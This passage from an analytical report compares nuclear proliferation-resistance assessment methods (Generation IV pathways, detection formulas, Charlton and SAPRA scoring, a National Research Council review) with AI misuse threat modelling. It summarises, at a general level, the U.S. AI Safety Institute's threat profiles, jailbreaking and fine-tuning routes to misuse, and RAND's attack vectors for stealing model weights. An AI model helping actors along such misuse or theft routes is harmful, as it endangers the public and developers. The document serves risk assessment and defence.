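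The working group accepts that conclusions based on these rankings are approximate, though often useful. Outside reviewers who see only the ranked categories also can't easily check whether the analysts chose the right ones or left out a pathway.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for AI developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, suggests a similar compromise. For chemical and biological risks, the institute thinks developers can usefully publish their general framework, broad categories of threat actor and how they chose their experts. It advises more care with detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios, newly identified routes and information about specific pathogens, all of which may be suitable to share only with a limited group. The institute encourages more openness about cyber risks, where possible, because security researchers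 can then correct a developer's assumptions.

### Ways of getting a model to misuse

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model has four broad routes to getting access to one: using a hosted model, altering a model whose weights are public, stealing weights, and training a new model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes unauthorised use, such as a customer jailbreaking a hosted model, from unauthorised access, such as an intruder breaking into the developer's systems. The institute also wants developers to protect information that would help someone recreate a model, which could be a step towards training a new one.

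Anyone can lawfully download an open-weight model, so acquiring one takes almost no effort and raises no suspicion. Training a new model is more like a state building hidden plants and using nothing from its declared ones. No barrier in the declared system can stop that, but the Generation IV working group still includes it among the threats. An AI assessor has a similar reason to include the training of new models, because strong safeguards on an existing model would provide little protection if an actor could easily train an equivalent one.

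The nuclear distinction between internal and external segments is less informative for AI. An internal segment at a nuclear plant takes place inside the declared system, where inspectors might notice it. If the system under assessment is defined by the model's weights, fine-tuning a downloaded copy is also internal, but it happens on a private computer that the developer can't see. Classifying the segment as internal therefore wouldn't indicate whether anyone could detect it.

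### Threat profiles

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, wrote voluntary guidelines mainly for the companies that first develop large general-purpose models. It recommends that a developer write a set of threat profiles before training a model. In each profile, the developer identifies the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the help a model could give with each task, and the harm itself. The chain is much like a nuclear pathway, with each task as a segment.

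Much of the chain may not involve AI. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a model may help with only some of the tasks, and that many harms also require physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Tasks done without the model resemble external segments, because they take place outside the system but the pathway fails without them. Existing controls on dangerous materials may therefore affect the real risk much more than the model does. A control on one material protects against every pathway that needs it, whichever model the actor uses, so it could form a success set by itself.

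The table compares the institute's way of describing threats with the two used in the Generation IV method.

| | Proliferation | Theft or sabotage at a nuclear site | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Actor* | The host state | Outsiders, insiders, or both together | States, violent groups, criminals, individuals |
| *Capabilities* | Skills, money, workforce, uranium and thorium, industry, nuclear plants | Knowledge, skills, tools and weapons, numbers, dedication | Expertise, time, access to materials, ability to use and alter AI models |
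| *Aim* | Number, type and quality of weapons | Disruption, release of radioactive material, theft | For example, espionage, extortion or a chemical or biological attack |
| *Strategy* | Diversion, misuse or hidden plants | Stealth, deceit or force | A chain of tasks leading to harm |

For chemical and biological weapons, the institute distinguishes states from non-state actors and gives three examples of the latter: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It then considers the barriers these actors face. Technical barriers include missing scientific knowledge and laboratory skill. Operational barriers include the need for premises, equipment and money, and suppliers' checks on their customers. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult and the fear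 of being identified.

An AI model can't provide a building, but it may explain a procedure or make a complicated project look manageable. If someone who would have given up the idea decides to try because of the model, the model has lowered a motivational barrier. Generation IV analysts would not count this effect, because they assume the actor has already decided to try. The institute also recommends considering barriers together, since a model that removes a technical barrier may make little difference if the operational ones remain.

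For cyberattacks, the institute groups actors mainly by motivation and sophistication. A developer can't predict what every hacker will do, but a criminal gang and an intelligence service pose different threats. To divide an attack into steps, the institute suggests using existing catalogues of attackers' techniques and models of the "kill chain", the security term for the stages of an attack. The developer then looks for bottlenecks, the steps that currently limit what a group can do and that a model might make easier.

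AI agents complicate this analysis because they may carry out several steps, or even a whole attack, with little human help. The institute recommends assessing combinations of steps as well as individual skills. A model that looks harmless on each step could still be dangerous if it can combine the steps using fewer resources than a person would need.

The chain of tasks also helps developers choose tests, much as the IAEA sets a detection objective for every step on a path. If a task is too dangerous to test directly, the institute suggests testing an important part of it or a harmless task that requires similar skills. It also recommends that red teams, testers who act as attackers, find the minimum access they need to reach their goal. This could be anything from a programming interface to the model's weights, so finding it helps show which routes to the model matter for a particular harm.

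The institute leaves developers to argue that their lists of profiles are complete. It recommends that they document how they chose the profiles, why they judged the coverage adequate and how they will add new ones. Developers can look for gaps with real data, case studies and expert opinion, and can study the misuse of similar models already in use. For cyber risks, they can also examine past attacks or run war games.

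This is a looser test of completeness than the Generation IV one, because a general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of the flow diagram that nuclear analysts can use to account for every stock and flow in a plant. People may also use the model in fields that its developer never considered.

### Putting numbers on a cyber pathway

The U.S. AI Safety Institute also shows how a developer might estimate the effect of a model on a whole category of cyberattacks. A model can let each attacker make more attempts, raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, or bring in people who could not have attacked before. In simplified form, the estimate is a product:

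Total harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attacker spends on each operation. Each operation then takes 80% of the time it used to, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If nothing else changes, total harm rises by the same factor, so the model adds risk equal to 25% of the original harm.

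The institute warns that the real effect is unlikely to be so simple. The extra targets may be harder to break into than the usual ones, which would make the increase smaller, but cheaper attacks may also draw in more attackers and make it larger. For rare but very damaging attacks, the institute suggests multiplying the damage by how much the model increases the likelihood of an attack.

A developer can make this kind of estimate without a complete list of routes, because it starts from the harm that a type of attack already causes. But the total alone won't show which step a safeguard should block, and it estimates risk rather than misuse resistance.

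### Theft of weights and of know-how

In a report for the think tank RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how an attacker could steal a model's weights. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of attacking, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. Dan Lahav, who heads Irregular, co-wrote the report. The researchers estimated how feasible each vector would be for different types of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and defined five levels of security. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives nine categories of attack, including running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials.

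An attack vector is closer to a segment than to a complete pathway, because an attacker may need several to steal a model and then still has to use it. In nuclear terms, RAND's list covers acquisition, while the U.S. AI Safety Institute's threat profiles mostly cover what an actor does with a model. An assessor would need both sources to trace a stolen model from the developer's server to the harm.

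Irregular describes the 38 vectors as "meaningfully distinct", which suggests that the list contains little duplication but does not show that it is complete.

RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the framework to algorithmic insights, the technical know-how behind advanced models, and identifies 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. Unlike weights, which are a digital file, insights are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee may give one away in a short conversation. The list of routes therefore depends on the target, as it does in the Generation IV procedure. Stolen insights could also make it easier to train a new model, so the study is relevant to that route too.

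RAND presents this framework as a way to work out what security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a particular insight from an attacker of a given ability. The Generation IV working group's evaluations are conditional in the same way.

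## The six measures and how pathways are compared

In the Generation IV International Forum working group's method, analysts list the pathways and then compare them on six measures, such as cost and the chance of detection. They estimate each measure on a scale called a metric. *Key Topics on Revision 6 of the PR&PP Methodology Report* (Bari, 2011) gives the example of height as a measure and metres as its metric. The group was still promoting the method in August 2025, when van der Ende presented *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection (PR&PP) Evaluation Methodology* (2025) at an IAEA meeting on fast reactors.

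Analysts estimate a value on the metric, then place it in one of five categories, from very low to very high. A higher category always means more resistance. The Generation IV International Forum offers these metrics and ranges as examples, and analysts may choose others to suit the threat.

| Measure | Example metric | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Chance that the state fails for technical reasons | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
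| Cost | Yearly cost as a share of the military budget | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–100% | Over 100% |
| Time | Time from the state's first action | Under 3 months | 3 months–1 year | 1–10 years | 10–30 years | Over 30 years |
| Material type | Ranked categories | Highly enriched uranium | Weapons-grade plutonium | Reactor-grade plutonium | Deep-burn plutonium | Low-enriched uranium |
| Detection probability | Chance that inspections detect the action | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
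| Detection resource efficiency | Gigawatt-years of electricity per person-day of inspection | Under 0.01 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.04–0.1 | 0.1–0.3 | Over 0.3 |

The first four measures depend mainly on intrinsic barriers. The two detection measures depend on both intrinsic and extrinsic barriers, since a plant's layout affects how much inspectors can see. The working group warns readers not to treat the categories as judgments of a technology. A "high" rating means only that a pathway looks hard on that measure compared with the other pathways in the study.

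### Difficulty, cost, time and material

Technical difficulty is the chance that a state tries a pathway and fails because the work is too hard for it. The difficulty may come from radiation, missing design information or components that other countries refuse to export. The estimate is a subjective probability for a state with particular skills. For example, a country with a commercial enrichment industry would probably find it easier to run a hidden enrichment plant than a country without such an industry would. The working group expects these estimates to fall over time because states keep learning.

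The percentage ranges at the extremes are narrow because an analyst should have strong grounds for calling failure almost certain or almost impossible. The middle range is wide because medium estimates are usually the most uncertain.

The cost rating also depends on the state's military budget. Suppose a pathway would cost $3 billion over five years, or $600 million a year. The working group suggests that a country with reactors but no wider fuel cycle might have a military budget of about $2 billion a year, and a country with a full fuel cycle about $20 billion. The pathway would take 30% of the smaller budget, which is a medium cost, but 3% of the larger one, which is very low. The estimate excludes the price of the declared nuclear system but includes any changes the state makes to it, such as those meant to deceive inspectors.

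Time is the minimum a state would need to acquire and process the material. Analysts usually count from the state's first action, such as diverting material, and stop before the state begins to make the weapon. An analyst who assumes that the state has already built a hidden plant will get a much shorter time than one who includes the time to build it, so the working group asks analysts to make such assumptions explicit.

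Breakout complicates the estimate further. A government that plans to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on a chosen date can prepare in advance. If inspectors discover its secret work early, it may have to hurry and may switch to a different target that it can use sooner.

Material type ranks materials by how much a state would prefer them for its first few weapons. It does not show whether a material is usable, and the working group points out that even deep-burn plutonium, which rates high, could be used in a weapon. Analysts estimate material type only for a complete pathway, but they estimate the other five measures for each segment. Material type is also linked to the other measures, since a state that settles for a less suitable material may need more time and money to build a reliable weapon. When the group issued the sixth revision in 2011, specialists were still debating the boundaries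 between the categories.

### Detection and what it costs

To detect a segment, inspectors have to notice something unusual and then establish that it has no innocent explanation. A broken seal may be an operator's mistake, and a delayed inspection may have a real safety reason. If the state might try to hide what it is doing, analysts treat each method of concealment as part of a separate pathway, and the working group does not let them widen the margin of error instead.

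Estimates are much less certain for work outside the declared plants. Inspectors may have to rely on satellite images, environmental samples and reports of suspicious purchases, and in 2011 the IAEA had no numerical goals for detecting hidden facilities. Estimates are also uncertain for a new reactor if nobody has yet planned how inspectors would monitor it.

Detection resource efficiency measures how much electricity a plant supports per unit of inspection effort. If a plant supports one gigawatt-year of electricity, about what a large reactor produces in a year, and needs 20 person-days of inspection, the value is 1/20 = 0.05 gigawatt-years per person-day, which is medium. Unlike the other five measures, this one probably doesn't matter to a state choosing a pathway, except where the inspectors' workload affects its chance of being caught.

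The working group acknowledges several problems with the example metric. One plant may make and process its fuel on site, which adds to the inspection time, while another may leave that work to a facility outside the study. Dividing by electricity output also ignores differences in how much inspection each unit of output requires. And a design can score badly because of a feature that makes it resistant. The group's example is the pebble-bed reactor, whose fuel comes in a very large number of small balls. This gives inspectors many items to account for, which lowers the efficiency score, but it may also make the reactor less useful to a proliferator.

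### Combining the segments

Analysts combine the segments of a pathway differently for each measure. For cost, they add up the segments, though one expensive segment often accounts for most of the total. They then spread the total over the pathway's duration to get a yearly figure, so a state that hurries may pay more per year for the same work.

The total time depends on whether the state completes the segments in sequence or in parallel. If one segment takes eight months and another takes six, the state needs 14 months to do them in sequence, which is medium on the example scale. If it can do both at once, it needs eight months, which is low. Analysts who assume parallel work have to check that the state has enough people and equipment for it.

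For detection, analysts calculate the chance that inspectors miss every segment and subtract it from one. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the chances of detecting each of *n* segments, and the detections are independent, the chance of detecting the pathway is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If a pathway has three segments that inspectors have a 10%, 50% and 10% chance of detecting, the chance that they miss all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. The chance that they detect at least one is therefore 59.5%.

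This calculation can help a designer decide where to improve detection. Raising the middle segment from 50% to 75% would bring the total to about 80%, while raising one of the weak segments from 10% to 35% would bring it to only about 71%. The same 25-point improvement raises the total more where detection is already strongest, though it may also cost more there.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the same inspectors or instruments may be watching several segments. A state that has deceived a camera once can probably do so again. In the three-segment example, the total could be as low as 50%, if inspectors who miss the middle segment always miss the others too, or as high as 70%, if they never detect more than one segment in the same attempt. Both figures are in the medium category, but the gap can be much larger with more segments. Ten segments with a 20% chance of detection each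 give a total of about 89% (high) if they are independent, but only 20% (low) if inspectors always detect all of them or none.

The working group also wants analysts to consider how long the state spends on each segment, since inspectors have more chances to notice slow work.

Analysts can use the same formula to combine technical difficulty across segments, replacing the chance of detection with the chance of failure. For detection resource efficiency, they add up the inspection time or money for all the segments, counting any shared instrument once, and compare the total with the electricity produced. They don't need to combine material type, because it describes the pathway as a whole.

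### One threat at a time

The method leaves out how likely a state is to try, so all these estimates are conditional on an attempt. In the example above, 59.5% is the chance that inspectors would detect the state if it tried.

*Guidelines for the Performance of Nonproliferation Assessments* (Mladineo, Olinger and colleagues, 2003) contrasts this with reactor safety. Engineers can estimate how often a serious reactor accident might begin, because the minor faults that can lead to one happen fairly often and leave records. Attempts to get nuclear weapons have left very little history to base such estimates on.

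The Generation IV working group reports its results separately for each threat. An analyst may compare two pathways for secret diversion, but may not average the results for secret diversion with those for open breakout, because that would require knowing how likely each threat is. A designer can instead list the pathways for each threat and look for changes that help against several of them.

### Why the working group does not weight the measures

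Even for a single threat, the six measures can rank pathways differently. One pathway may be quick but easy to detect, while another is slow but well hidden. An analyst could weight each measure and add up the results, but the weights would have to reflect the state's priorities. A government that expects an invasion might accept a high chance of detection to save a year, while one that depends on foreign trade might wait much longer to avoid being caught.

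The working group does not combine the six measures into one score because it considers simple weights too dependent on assumptions about a state's preferences, which may well be wrong. Analysts may include a preference if it is part of the threat they were asked to study, for example if the state is determined to avoid detection. Weights could pose a similar problem for AI, since a criminal and an intelligence agency may differ in how much they mind a developer noticing them.

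Without weights, analysts can still rank some pathways. One pathway dominates another if it is at least as attractive to the state on every measure and more attractive on at least one. No sensible set of priorities would reverse that order. The working group, drawing partly on Mladineo and colleagues, uses the term "efficient frontier" for the pathways that no other pathway dominates. To rank the pathways on the frontier, analysts must decide how much a state would give up on one measure to gain on another.

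### A worked comparison

The Generation IV International Forum gives an example with four unnamed pathways. A range means that the analysts are unsure which category applies.

| Measure | Pathway 1 | Pathway 2 | Pathway 3 | Pathway 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Cost | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |
| Time | Very low | Low | High to very high | Low to medium |
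| Material type | Very low | Very low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Detection probability | Very low | Very low to low | Medium to high | High to very high |
| Detection resource efficiency | Low | Low | Low to high | Medium to high |

A lower rating makes a pathway more attractive to the state. Pathway 1 is at least as attractive as pathway 2 on every measure. It is quicker, its chance of detection is the same or lower, and the other four ratings are equal. Pathway 1 therefore dominates pathway 2, which is not on the frontier.

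For the state, none of pathways 1, 3 and 4 is better than another on every measure. Pathway 1 is cheaper and faster than pathways 3 and 4, gives the state a more desirable material and carries less risk of detection, but it is technically harder. Pathway 4 is faster than pathway 3, but inspectors are probably more likely to detect it.

A pathway's overall score would depend on the weights given to the measures. Suppose an analyst gives the five categories the values 1 to 5, takes the midpoint of each range and adds up the six measures with equal weights. (The working group does not do this, and treating the gaps between categories as equal is an assumption.) Pathway 1 gets 8 points, pathway 2 gets 9.5, and pathways 3 and 4 tie at 17. Slightly more weight on time would then make pathway 4 look more attractive to the state than pathway 3, while slightly more weight on detection would reverse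 that order.

On this scale, pathway 1 is much more attractive than pathway 3 or 4. If the other five measures had equal weights, a state would prefer pathway 3 or 4 only if it gave technical difficulty more than ten times the weight of each of the others. Both pathways are still on the efficient frontier, which shows that some possible set of priorities might favour each of them but does not show that many states would choose them.

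The frontier can also contain many pathways. If two pathways were ranked at random and independently on six measures, with no ties, the chance that one would dominate the other would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Real measures are often correlated, so dominance should be more common than that, but a large study may still end with many pathways that its analysts cannot rank.

The working group also lets analysts show pathways off the frontier, because those pathways may reveal a weakness or a useful design feature. Officials may focus on the few measures that matter most to them, but the group still wants the full results to include all six.

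### Measures for theft and sabotage

For physical protection, the working group uses three measures. The probability of adversary success is the chance that a thief or saboteur completes the pathway. Consequences are the harm that follows, measured, for example, by the amount and quality of stolen material or the spread of a radioactive release. Physical protection resources are the people, equipment and money the defenders need.

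Here the group does combine two of the measures, multiplying the probability of success by the consequences to get a pathway's risk. It then asks how much the defenders would have to spend to reduce that risk. An attack with a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage has a risk of $5 million. An attack with a 1% chance of causing $500 million has the same risk, but the group notes that a government may worry more about the rarer, larger one.

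### Methods that produce one number

Other analysts have accepted the need for weights. In multi-attribute utility analysis, they convert each relevant fact about a system into a score between 0 and 1, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. William Charlton of Texas A&M University described such a method in an appendix to a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy. Charlton, LeBouf and colleagues published the approach in a 2007 journal article, *Proliferation Resistance Assessment Methodology for Nuclear Fuel Cycles*.

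Charlton's version has 14 attributes, including the concentration of the material, the radiation from it and how often the operator measures the stock. For each step of the fuel cycle:

PR = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*₁₄*u*₁₄

Here PR is the step's resistance, *w* is an attribute's weight, *u* is the step's score on that attribute, and the weights add up to 1. Charlton set the weights using questionnaires sent to 32 people in fields such as nuclear security, smuggling and law enforcement, and 24 returned them complete.

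The weights show how much each improvement adds to the total. Monthly measurement scores 0.5 and daily measurement scores 0.85. The attribute has a weight of 0.09, so switching from monthly to daily measurement adds 0.35 × 0.09, or about 0.03. Handling the material only in large or heavy items adds 0.06, about twice as much. The weights are published, so anyone who thinks this undervalues measurement can change them.

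Charlton then combines the steps into a single figure for the whole fuel cycle:

NS = Σ(*mᵢ* × *tᵢ* × PR*ᵢ*) / Σ(*mᵢ* × *tᵢ*)

Charlton calls NS the total nuclear security measure, *mᵢ* is the amount of material in step *i*, and *tᵢ* is the time it spends there. NS is an average that gives more weight to steps that hold more material for longer. The National Research Council committee describes the scale as running from 0 (complete vulnerability) to 1 (complete resistance).

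An average can hide a weak step. Suppose the material spends one year in a process that scores 0.4, then nine years in storage that scores 0.9. If the amount of material stays the same, the fuel cycle scores (0.4 + 9 × 0.9)/10 = 0.85. Nine more years in storage would raise the score to about 0.87, although the weak step would be as weak as before and a state could still divert material there. Charlton's method also tracks the score over time, and the drop is visible only in that record.

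Missing information can also raise a system's total score. One attribute is the chance that someone could move material without detection, which analysts can estimate only from a detailed study of the plant. If they lack such a study, Charlton suggests giving every system in the comparison the best possible score on that attribute. This keeps the comparison fair but adds 0.07 to every total, so the totals are useful mainly for comparing those systems with one another.

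Charlton used the method to compare seven fuel cycles. Inspections greatly increased the scores of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and no fuel cycle eliminated the risk of proliferation. The method covers diversion and theft of material but not the misuse of technology.

The French method SAPRA (Simplified Approach for Proliferation Resistance Assessment) divides a pathway into four stages: diversion, transport, transformation of the material, and weapon fabrication. *New Tool for Proliferation Resistance Evaluation* (Metcalf, 2009) describes how a panel of experts rates each barrier from 0 (no barrier) to 4 (an extremely strong barrier). Analysts scale the ratings to between 0 and 1, average them within each stage, and then average the four stages.

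Averaging the stages treats them as if a strong one could make up for a weak one, but a state has to complete all of them. Suppose one stage is impossible and scores 1, while the other three score 0.2. A state could never complete this pathway, yet its average is 0.4, the same as for a pathway with four stages that score 0.4 each, which a state might complete. The rule for detection probability instead gives the chance that inspectors detect at least one segment. For independent segments with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 10%, that chance is 59.5%, while the average is about 23%.

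Metcalf also objects that SAPRA treats barriers as equally important, and that including too many factors in the average dilutes each one. The thesis presents a more elaborate tool, PRAETOR, which combines 63 inputs into one number through three levels of detail. Specialists can study the individual inputs while officials look at the four stages. Metcalf took the weights from a survey of 33 people, some from outside the nonproliferation field.

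An assumption about the state can easily enter a score by accident, as happened in an earlier version of that tool. Its developer gave all the attributes equal weight, so the noise from a hidden plant counted as much as its radioactive releases. The developer also made the weights add up to 2 to simplify the mathematics. According to Metcalf, that total unintentionally implied that the state liked to take risks.

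Cleary, Rexroth and colleagues (2007), some of whom had worked on two single-number methods, SAPRA and the Texas A&M method, concluded in *Strengthening the Foundations of Proliferation Assessment Tools* that analysts learn more from carrying out an assessment than from "any final number". They considered such tools most useful as a checklist of features to consider. They also warned that inputs often overlap. If one property of a material affects both how hard it is to handle and how easy it is to detect, a simple sum may count that property twice.

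The choice of method may matter less for broad conclusions than for close comparisons. The National Research Council committee reviewed six methods, including those of Texas A&M, SAPRA and the Generation IV forum, and found their results consistent. In all six, enrichment and reprocessing were the steps with the weakest barriers. The committee also reported that US nonproliferation officials were reluctant to rely on a "single rolled-up measure", though it pointed out that none of the methods has to reduce its results to a single measure.

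Without a single score, however, an assessment may not favour any option. When the US government was planning its Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, analysts used the Generation IV method to compare fuel cycles that recycled all, some or none of certain materials in used fuel. Each option had different risks and benefits, so the analysts did not identify a preferred one. In a draft environmental study prepared at the same time, the US Department of Energy named recycling as its preferred option.

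## Criticisms of proliferation resistance scoring

In 2013 the National Research Council committee looked for cases in which a formal resistance assessment had influenced US policy. It asked both of its sponsors in the US Department of Energy and many of the officials who briefed it, and they gave two examples. One was the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership assessment, which had ended without a preferred option.

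One sponsor of the review, the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, wanted guidance on choosing future American fuel cycles. Another, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which handles nonproliferation, wanted a better way to judge the risks of nuclear power around the world. The committee found the general approach sound but poorly executed, and it did not support spending more on research into such methods.

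### The six methods under review

The committee defined a "predefined framework" as a method in which analysts rate each step of a fuel cycle against a fixed list of attributes. It chose six, including the TOPS, SAPRA, Texas A&M and Generation IV methods. The fifth, from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, adapts the TOPS barriers to Japan's plans for fast reactors. In the sixth, Risk-Informed Proliferation Analysis, analysts use influence diagrams to look for a state's most likely routes to a weapon. The committee found no example of anyone applying it to a specific case. The committee left out the IAEA's INPRO method because the specialists developing it had not yet agreed on scales for some of its indicators.

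The table summarises what the committee found about how each method handled expert judgement and doubt.

| Method | How analysts collected judgements | Uncertainty | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPS | Not stated | None reported | None reported |
| Japan Atomic Energy Agency | Not stated | None reported | For some attributes |
| SAPRA | Not stated | None reported | For some attributes |
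| Texas A&M | Questionnaires | Within one attribute | None reported |
| Risk-Informed Proliferation Analysis | Not stated | None reported | None reported |
| Generation IV | Questionnaires | Broad ranges only | None reported |

### Two cases of policy use

There is little sign that the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership assessment affected the US Department of Energy's preference for recycling. The other case, an analysis with the Generation IV method, had clearer consequences. South Korea wanted American consent to use pyroprocessing, a way of recycling used fuel, on fuel that had come from the United States. The US government had earlier decided that pyroprocessing did not count as reprocessing and was acceptable. The later analysis compared a more developed version of pyroprocessing with PUREX, the conventional form of reprocessing, and found a negligible difference in their proliferation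 resistance when both were measured against a fuel cycle without recycling. The US government used this result as part of its justification for changing its policy. South Korea was still contesting the change in 2013, and the two countries had begun a joint ten-year study of how to manage used fuel.

The National Research Council committee cites the same 2008 assessment for both cases, so the record of use is even more limited than two examples suggest. The committee concluded from the South Korean case that analysts should reassess a technology while engineers are still developing it, because new details can change the result.

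NNSA officials said they rarely used the frameworks because they disliked a single combined score. They also worried that people would use a framework to make decisions rather than to inform them, and would take "proliferation-resistant" to mean "proliferation-proof". They preferred to assemble a team of specialists for each question, often working closely with intelligence agencies. As far as the committee could tell, these teams worked systematically but did not follow a fixed framework.

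The committee treated frequency of use as an indirect sign of usefulness, though it is a rough one, since officials may ignore a good method out of habit. Officials also told the committee that the frameworks had not revealed any proliferation problems they didn't already know about, which is harder to dismiss. The TOPS task force had said much the same of its own preliminary assessment, whose findings mostly "reinforced the judgments that had arisen over the years".

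### Choosing and questioning the experts

All six methods depend on specialists for their ratings. The committee compared how analysts had gathered these judgements with guidance from two US regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Environmental Protection Agency. Under the NRC's guidance, a formal expert elicitation usually involves subject specialists, a generalist who knows the whole topic, and a "normative" expert trained in probability, statistics and decision analysis. A discussion leader asks each specialist to explain their estimate in front of the others. This helps to show whether they all understood the question the same way and lets them challenge each other and change their minds. The organisers document the whole process.

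None of the six methods came with a record of how analysts selected the experts, or any mention of using a normative expert or a generalist. Questionnaires leave out much of the discussion that makes formal elicitation useful. For example, the people who set the Texas A&M weights apparently did not have to defend their answers to one another.

The Generation IV International Forum working group had already conceded much of this in its sixth revision, two years before the review. It warned that informal elicitations often produce "demonstrably biased or otherwise flawed answers". Experts may underestimate uncertainty, rely too much on first impressions or let colleagues' beliefs influence them. The group outlined a formal procedure to reduce these problems:

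1. The organisers recruit four to six experts with diverse views, and a facilitator who has no stake in the outcome.
2. They train the experts in the method and in how to recognise common biases.
3. Each expert receives background papers and a questionnaire, estimates the measures for each pathway, and records any uncertainties and assumptions.
4. The facilitator circulates a draft report showing where the experts disagree, then a second draft that takes account of their comments.
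5. The experts meet, in person or online, to discuss the remaining disagreements and reach a consensus if they can.

The group kept the procedure small because an elicitation with tens or hundreds of experts could take years and cost millions of dollars, which would be impractical for most of the forum's needs.

The National Research Council committee judged the changes insufficient, partly because experts would still answer a survey form and the guidance did not call for a normative expert or a generalist. This judgment seems slightly harsh, because the procedure ends with a discussion and the facilitator has to understand elicitation and its biases. Separate first estimates also make it harder for one confident person to sway the others. But most of the debate happens after the experts have committed to numbers, and it concentrates on points where they disagree, so a mistake they all share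 could easily survive.

The more serious weakness is that the method, as the working group states, does not require a formal elicitation, so analysts can follow the method correctly and still rely on informal opinion. In 2025 van der Ende, presenting the method for the group, urged analysts to use elicitation techniques with experts from several disciplines but did not describe them as compulsory.

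### Uncertainty and sensitivity

An uncertainty analysis shows how widely a result could vary given uncertain inputs, while a sensitivity analysis shows which inputs and assumptions affect the result most. The National Research Council committee suggested that sensitivity may matter more than the final result, since it can show an official which assumption to question.

In the pathway discussed earlier, inspectors have a 10%, 50% and 10% chance of detecting three independent segments. The overall chance of detection is 59.5%, which is medium on the Generation IV example scale. If the experts think the middle figure could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the overall chance could be anywhere from about 43% to 76%, and the upper end of that range is in the high category. An analyst who reported only "medium" would hide the fact that the experts' doubt about a single segment could change the rating.

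The Generation IV International Forum working group asks analysts to begin with rough estimates of uncertainty and to list the parameters that most affect the results. Analysts may be able to give percentiles in a very detailed study, but the group expects most studies to describe a range in words. The committee accepted that the Generation IV, Texas A&M and Risk-Informed Proliferation Analysis methods could in theory support full numerical analyses of this kind, but complained that it had not seen analysts carry them out.

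According to van der Ende, the working group's study of an example sodium-cooled fast reactor could identify even small differences between design options in a misuse scenario. A designer can act on a small difference only if it is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, or if the same errors affect both options equally.

### Judgement that looks like measurement

When analysts score, weight and combine expert opinions, the result can look like the output of an objective model. The National Research Council committee found that people had mistaken the frameworks for objective models. Officials were therefore wary that a seemingly quantitative result might end up determining policy.

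Even inputs that look like physical facts can rest on judgement. Some analysts assume that radiation above a certain level protects nuclear material from theft. Other experts have argued for a level five times as high. A fuel with radiation between the two levels would pass one test and fail the other, even if everyone agreed on the measurement.

The National Research Council committee also described how a useful number can be misused. NNSA had developed a "figure of merit" that rates how attractive a material would be to someone making a weapon. The calculation hides sensitive details, so American officials can discuss materials more fully with foreign partners and the public. The committee learned that the Office of Nuclear Energy planned to use this figure when choosing future nuclear systems. But the figure describes a material as it is and leaves out how much processing would turn a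 low-risk material into a higher-risk one. The committee noted that this omission had been a problem with pyroprocessing.

A more political worry is that an assessment may defend a choice its sponsor has already made. In *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology*, Acton (2009), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this worry about SAPRA, a method developed by a French group that included the nuclear company Areva. Areva strongly supported reprocessing, and SAPRA gave fuel cycles comparable ratings with or without it. Acton pointed out that the Generation IV method, which he considered more transparent and systematic, had led to the opposite conclusion. He wanted states to agree on one common, unbiased method.

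This and the committee's finding that the six methods gave consistent results could both be true, because two methods can agree that reprocessing is a weak step while disagreeing about how much it lowers the rating of a whole fuel cycle.

The Generation IV working group recommends that outside experts review any assessment that will inform a decision, and that analysts publish enough intermediate results for reviewers to reproduce the conclusions. It also wants a reactor's designers to be key members of the assessment team. Designers know the system best, but they have an interest in a good rating. Cipiti, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection White Papers* that the working group prepared its reviews of six reactor types jointly with the committees developing those reactors. Companies also assess their own designs. The Canadian firm Moltex, for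 example, carried out a preliminary assessment to argue that inspectors could adequately monitor its planned fuel-recycling plant.

To reduce the role of opinion, Chirayath and colleagues have documented procedures for calculating the values of their attributes from simulations of the reactor core in normal operation and in certain cases of misuse. This partly answers the committee's criticism, but the team chose its attributes by reviewing earlier methods and consulting experts. Judgement therefore still determines what analysts measure, and they could agree exactly on the value of an attribute that hardly matters to a state. Judgement will also affect how they interpret the values.

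### Assessments that go out of date

Analysts often assess fuel cycles that nobody expects to deploy for 20 or 30 years. They know some of the physics, such as how quickly radioactive materials decay, but they don't yet know how engineers will lay out the pipes, how operators will move material between sites, or which country will own the plant. According to the National Research Council committee, poor monitoring during transport or a careless pipe layout could significantly lower the barriers to proliferation.

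Such details can also affect assessments of reactor safety. Engineers have assessed the accident risk of every American nuclear power plant, and the committee noted that results can differ significantly even between two adjacent units of the same type. It concluded that a resistance assessment has a limited "shelf life" and that analysts should repeat it at key stages of development.

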